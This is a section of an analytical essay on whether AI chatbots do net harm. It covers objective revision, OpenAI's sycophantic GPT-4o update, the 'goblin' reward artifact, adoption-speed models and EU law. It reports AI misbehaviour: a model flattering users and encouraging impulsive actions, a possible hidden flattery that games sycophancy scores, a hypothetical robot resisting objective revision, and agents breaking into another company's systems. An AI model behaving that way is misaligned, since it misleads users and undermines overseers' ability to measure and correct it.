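Reassuring results deserve the same scrutiny. In the earlier hypothetical, a study with a million people in each group would fail about 94% of the time to detect a chatbot that causes 6,000 extra cases a year. It would also usually find nothing if the chatbot were harmless, so a null result would be very weak evidence that the chatbot is harmless.

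## What corrects, offsets or prevents the harm

Premise 4, that nothing offsets the damage or corrects it in time, is false of any system that its developers fix early enough or that does more good than harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a model to show how an incomplete objective can do unlimited damage, and to study two ways of preventing it.

### Two remedies and a speed condition

The first remedy is a robot that leaves every unmentioned attribute unchanged. The designer gives this robot a proxy equal to the human's true utility with the unmentioned attributes fixed at their starting values. By Proposition 2 of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, the proxy then equals the true utility in every state the robot can reach, so increasing the proxy also increases the human's utility.

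The recommendation feed starts at (1, 1, 6, 6), where the numbers stand for revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. If the system had to keep diversity and well-being at 6, it could use the spare budget to raise revenue and engagement quality to 3.74 each, and would then have to stop. Utility would never fall, and it would end at 19.48, slightly below the maximum of 20.

It is hard to make an AI system protect things nobody has listed for it. Researchers have tried penalizing a system for any change it makes to the world, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain hard to do robustly. The penalty suits a robot carrying a box better than a chatbot, because people use chatbots to change how they work and learn.

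The second remedy is to keep revising the objective. At regular intervals, the human checks the state of the world and keeps the objective, replaces it or switches the robot off. This fails against the worst possible robot, which could sacrifice an enormous amount of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before the first check. By Proposition 3, the only safe policy against such a robot is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which lowers an attribute missing from its objective only when this frees resources for the attributes in the objective.

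With an efficient robot, the designer should build the proxy from the attributes on which one more unit of budget would currently add the most utility. Theorem 3 guarantees that, within some distance of the current state, every gain in this proxy is also a gain in utility. Proposition 4 adds a condition on speed. If the world changes at a rate below ε and the human checks every δ units of time, the world moves less than εδ between checks. As long as this distance stays within the region that Theorem 3 covers, the human can revise the proxy before it starts to do harm.

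Suppose the feed's revenue and engagement quality each rise by 0.5 a month, and utility peaks at 20 when both reach 5. If the designers learn of the peak a month late, both are at 5.5 and utility has fallen to 19.89. If the system moved four times as fast, the same delay would put both at 7 and utility at 16. The slower system would do the same damage if the designers took four months to find out.

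The total damage depends on how fast the harm accumulates multiplied by how long people take to notice it. A slow harm does less damage only if people notice it promptly, and it may do more if its slowness is the reason nobody looked.

The remedy also requires designers to know which attributes currently matter most, but the feed's designers left out community well-being because it was so hard to measure. The system also must not hinder them from changing its objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell are thinking of a robot that resists revision, but customers who like the current version can have a similar effect on a company. Some losses are also permanent, although the designers of a feed can usually move it back from 7 to 5.

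### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

A fuller account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains what had changed in training. OpenAI scores a model's answers on several signals, such as whether they are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but its early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

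OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests a model had to pass before release measured it. The update did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in a controlled comparison liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI trusted the positive results and released it, which it later called the wrong decision.

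The release reached all users on Friday, 25 April. OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the next two days and had concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI took about three days from the start of the release to recognize the problem and about five to remove the update.

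This is good evidence against premise 4 for one kind of harm, but the circumstances were unusually favourable. The change was sudden, so people could compare the model with the one they had used the week before, and it was visible in ordinary conversations. OpenAI also still had the old version and ran every copy of the model itself. A company that has let people download a model cannot take the copies back. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) recommends that developers keep the kind of control OpenAI had, so that they can reverse a release they come to regret.

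Five days was also long enough for some harm. Nobody has published how many users acted on bad advice in that time, and restoring the old model did not reverse those actions.

### What came back, and what took longer to find

The version OpenAI restored was less sycophantic than the update but still somewhat sycophantic. GPT-5 replaced it as the default in August 2025, and OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* claims significant advances in minimizing sycophancy. In the figures quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy on a fixed set of test messages, and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052. In early measurements on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. The same commentary argues that training against one recognizable behaviour may teach a model to flatter people in ways they don't notice, which would improve the scores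 and make the problem harder to find.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5, then restored it for paying customers after some of them said they preferred its warmth and conversational style. It removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026). If ChatGPT had 800 million users, that would be 800,000 people. Users whom the model may have served badly therefore helped delay its removal. They may have been right about what was good for them, since warmth is a real benefit and many of them used the model for creative work.

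At least 13 lawsuits allege harm from GPT-4o, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which summarizes reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*. The cases include suicides that followed long conversations, though the cases do not establish that the chatbot caused the deaths. OpenAI says its newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of responses during long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model.

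*“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) studied how a conversation's history changes the way models respond to delusional beliefs. It concludes that short tests may underestimate how dangerous some models are in long conversations and miss the strengths of others. Some models resisted delusions well, so the study calls the reinforcement of delusions a preventable alignment failure. A developer can hardly claim that this behaviour is unavoidable in chatbots if competing models can avoid it.

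Outside researchers cannot assume that a correction will last. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that a model tested through the same programming interface reversed its behaviour within two months. A company can reintroduce a fault as quickly as it can fix one, sometimes overnight, and an audit of last month's version may not apply to this month's.

A less serious fault took OpenAI much longer to trace. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. A check of its verbal habits found that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175%, but the level did not seem alarming at the time. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that the company found the cause only after launching GPT-5.4. ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, and the reward used to train it had favoured metaphors about goblins and similar creatures.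 This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin".

The habit had also spread to answers without that personality, and some of those answers had gone into the training data for later models. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it had the habit too, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool to suppress the habit.

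A model that mentions goblins too often does little harm, and counting the word "goblin" is enough to detect the problem. Yet the episode lasted months, compared with days for the sycophantic update, largely because the change was gradual and no single answer looked wrong. If a reward had instead made each model slightly more deferential than the last, OpenAI could not have detected the change by counting a single word.

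### A system safe enough to release but not to benefit society

Developers may also prevent harm by not releasing a system. A self-interested developer will hold back a system that is so unreliable that releasing it would lose money. Guest and colleagues point out that making such a system somewhat better aligned can therefore leave society worse off. They call this the dangerous valley, where a system is safe enough for its developer to profit from releasing it but not safe enough for the release to benefit society.

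A developer bears only part of the harm its system causes, so it breaks even at a lower level of alignment than society does. Suppose a system's alignment, *a*, runs from 0 to 1 and the harm from releasing it is 100(1 − *a*). The developer gains 30 from the release and bears 40% of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers. Society, including the developer, gains 50 before subtracting the harm. The developer breaks even when 30 = 40(1 − *a*), which gives *a* = 0.25. Society breaks even when 50 = 100(1 − *a*), which gives *a* = 0.5.

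| Alignment | Harm if released | Developer's net gain from release | Society's net gain from release | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80 | −2 | −30 | No release, so no loss |
| 0.25 | 75 | 0 | −25 | Release becomes worthwhile for the developer |
| 0.4 | 60 | 6 | −10 | Release, and society loses 10 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 10 | 0 | Release, and society breaks even |
| 0.7 | 30 | 18 | 20 | Release, and society gains 20 |

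Raising alignment from 0.2 to 0.4 leaves society worse off by 10, even though the more aligned system would do less harm than the less aligned one if the developer released both. Raising it further to 0.7 turns the loss into a gain of 20. The valley is therefore a reason not to stop halfway, and Guest and colleagues still expect work on alignment to be highly beneficial overall.

Making the developer pay for more of the harm would narrow the valley. In this example it closes when the developer pays for 60% of the harm, the same as its share of the benefits (30 out of 50). If the developer paid for all of it, it would release nothing below *a* = 0.7, although society would benefit from systems above 0.5. Guest and colleagues suggest licences that let a regulator block a release, and agreements under which developers share extremely large profits with the public.

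They address large-scale accidents and misuse and provide no numbers, so they do not show that any existing chatbot is in the valley. They also mostly assume that the developer knows the risk fairly accurately. The GPT-4o update suggests that a developer can misjudge even its own product. In that case, higher liability would help only by giving the developer a reason to test more carefully.

### Whether slow adoption gives institutions time

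In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-known case that society will have time to adapt. They treat the invention of AI methods, the development of products and adoption as separate stages, and adoption depends on how fast people and organizations change. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy at a similar pace, especially in fields such as medicine where mistakes can cause serious harm.

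"AI as Normal Technology" argues that if AI is a normal technology, then inequality, job losses, discrimination and the erosion of trust deserve more attention than a sudden catastrophe. The paper favors a policy of resilience, which means improving society's ability to notice and absorb many kinds of harm, since nobody can predict which ones will occur.

Chatbots, however, have spread quickly. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025, three years after its launch (*LLM Spirals of Delusion*), and reportedly 1.2 billion by September 2026. Microsoft estimated in 2026 that one-sixth of the world's population had adopted generative AI by late 2025 (cited in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*).

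Narayanan and Kapoor make a good case that user counts like these overstate how much people rely on a technology. In one 2024 US survey, about 40% of adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. A hospital whose doctors ask a chatbot about drug names relies on it far less than one that lets it prescribe. People have probably come to rely on AI more since then, but a larger number of users does not by itself show how much more.

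Slow adoption gives less protection once people use a system. OpenAI's sycophantic update reached its users within two days, without anyone having to install anything or redesign a factory. A technology can also affect institutions that have not adopted it. A court that bans chatbots from its offices still receives filings that litigants write with them, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 without Hugging Face having to adopt them.

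Time also helps only if institutions use it. The US federal courts had more than two years between ChatGPT's launch and the busiest period of filings yet studied, but they could not hire more judges. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about how long it takes to reorganize a hospital, but the institutions that have to respond to harm are also slow to reorganize, for many of the same reasons.

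### How fast to adopt when damage may be permanent

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman ask how fast people should adopt a new technology, rather than how fast they will. In their model, the new technology is more productive than the old one and improves faster, but it may turn out to be harmful. Society learns over time whether it is harmful, and if so, some of the sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back.

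A simple example shows why gradual adoption can be best. Suppose a sector gains 10 a year by using a technology that has a 10% chance of being harmful. If it is harmful, the harm has a 30% chance of appearing each year, and the technology does no damage before then. When the harm appears, a sector that has already adopted the technology has probability *h* of being unable to switch back, in which case it loses 1,000. Otherwise it switches back without loss.

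Adopting this year instead of next gains 10 but has an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.3 × *h* × 1,000, or 30*h*, so adopting now is worthwhile only in sectors where *h* is below one in three. That might include drafting advertisements, but not replacing the people who know how to run a power grid.

Each year without harm makes it less likely that the technology is harmful, so sectors with a higher risk of being unable to stop using it can start to adopt it.

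| Years without harm | Chance the technology is harmful | Adopt if the chance of being stuck is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 33% |
| 1 | 7.2% | 46% |
| 2 | 5.2% | 65% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 91% |
| 4 | 2.6% | Any level |

The cutoff rises by more each year. Adoption also starts slowly and then accelerates on the best path in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. They also find that faster improvement is a reason to adopt more slowly if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity. In the example, the gain from adopting a year early depends on the technology's current productivity, but the damage depends on how powerful it later becomes. If faster improvement raised the later loss from 1,000 to 1,500, the first cutoff would fall from 33% to 22%.

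Firms that bear only part of the damage adopt the technology too early. If they bore 40% of it, as in the dangerous valley example, they would adopt immediately wherever the chance of being stuck was below 83%. A tax on the technology would slow them down, but a single rate for every sector generally cannot produce the best path, because it does not make the sectors that impose the most damage on other people wait longest.

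These conclusions depend heavily on a probability that nobody knows. If the chance of harm were 1% instead of 10%, every sector in the example should adopt the technology at once. The example also assumes that information arrives at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. But people learned much of what they know about chatbots by using them, and a year without anyone using GPT-4o's update would have revealed very little about it. That favours starting with limited use in places where mistakes are reversible. OpenAI did try its update on a small group first, but learned only that the group liked it, so limited use helps only if somebody measures the right thing.

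### Whether the benefits outweigh the harm

Some of the benefits that could offset the harm are well documented. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support workers as their company introduced a language-model assistant. The assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15% on average. Less experienced workers gained the most, while the most experienced worked slightly faster but with slightly lower quality.

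Chatbots may do more good where skilled help is scarce. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), researchers from OpenAI and Penda Health, a Kenyan clinic operator, compared 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians who had a language model checking their decisions made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to doctors who reviewed the records. But their patients were not significantly more likely to say they felt better, and OpenAI had an interest in the result.

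In Nigeria, a World Bank team led by Martín De Simone (*From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, 2025) offered secondary-school pupils six weeks of after-school lessons using a chatbot, guided by a teacher. Pupils offered the lessons scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than a comparison group on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI. The comparison group got no extra lessons, so part of the gain may have come from the extra teaching time.

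Each of these effects comes from one use in one place, and effects across an economy can be much smaller. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records. Workers who used chatbots reported saving about 3% of their time, but Humlum and Vestergaard found no detectable effect on earnings or recorded hours.

Judging net harm requires putting benefits and harms on a common scale. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson tried to do this for benefits in 2025 by asking Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The average was $98, or about $97 billion a year for the 82 million adults who used it. US agencies typically value preventing one death at about $13 million, so by this accounting, about 7,500 extra deaths a year would cancel the benefit if there were no other harms. If all of those deaths were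 suicides, they would raise the country's annual total of about 49,000 by about 15%. A rise that large would show up in national statistics, although people might still dispute its cause.

This calculation makes net harm from suicides alone look unlikely for the United States so far, but it does not settle the question. The $98 is only what users think the technology is worth to them, so it omits effects on everyone else, including litigants who wait longer because of chatbot-written filings and patients whose doctors make fewer mistakes. Users may also value a chatbot more because they have become dependent on it, and then their dependence would count as a benefit.

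Some losses to third parties are gains to others. If AI lowers translators' wages, their customers pay less. Economists call this a pecuniary externality because it works through prices. Korinek and Balwit say social alignment should take such effects into account because they can increase inequality. Counting only the lost wages would overstate the total harm, but the total doesn't show who bears it.

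Not everyone would also accept that enough small benefits can make up for any harm. Korinek and Balwit note that the usual welfare calculations consider only consequences and may miss other things that matter ethically. Societies often deal with this by giving people rights. If an AI system discriminated illegally against a few thousand applicants, a court would not excuse the discrimination just because millions of other people had saved an hour a week.

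A convincing verdict of net harm would need a comparison with a world without AI, a rule for weighing losses against gains, and data on people who do not use AI, collected over a period long enough to show slow effects on skills and institutions. No study has collected such data for chatbots. A verdict of net benefit would need the same things, so the measured gains are a reason to doubt that chatbots have made society worse off, but they do not prove that chatbots have made it better off.

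### What European law requires

Law can make correction depend less on a developer's goodwill. The European Union's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses such a risk. Systemic risk includes reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, if that harm can spread widely through products built on the model.

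Developers of such models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks they find. They must also protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the authorities. These duties took effect in August 2025, although developers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Signatories to a voluntary code of practice must always examine four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

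Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, run its own evaluation of a model, and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers have been in force for only two months, so it is too early to judge how firmly the Commission will use them.

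The power to withdraw a model matters most for premise 4, because it allows a correction the developer does not want to make. The fines may have less effect. A company with a turnover of €10 billion can be fined at most €300 million. If its model caused €5 billion of harm, the maximum fine would raise the company's share of that harm by only 6 percentage points. In the earlier example of the dangerous valley, a rise from 40% to 46% would move the point of release from 0.25 to about 0.35, still well below the 0.5 at which society breaks even. The Commission also cannot fine a company that has broken no rule, however much harm its model does.

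Developers' duty to report serious incidents should shorten the delay before anyone responds to a death or a major cyberattack. It will do less for harms that have no identifiable incident, such as a court's waiting time growing by a few days each month because many people are filing reasonable claims.
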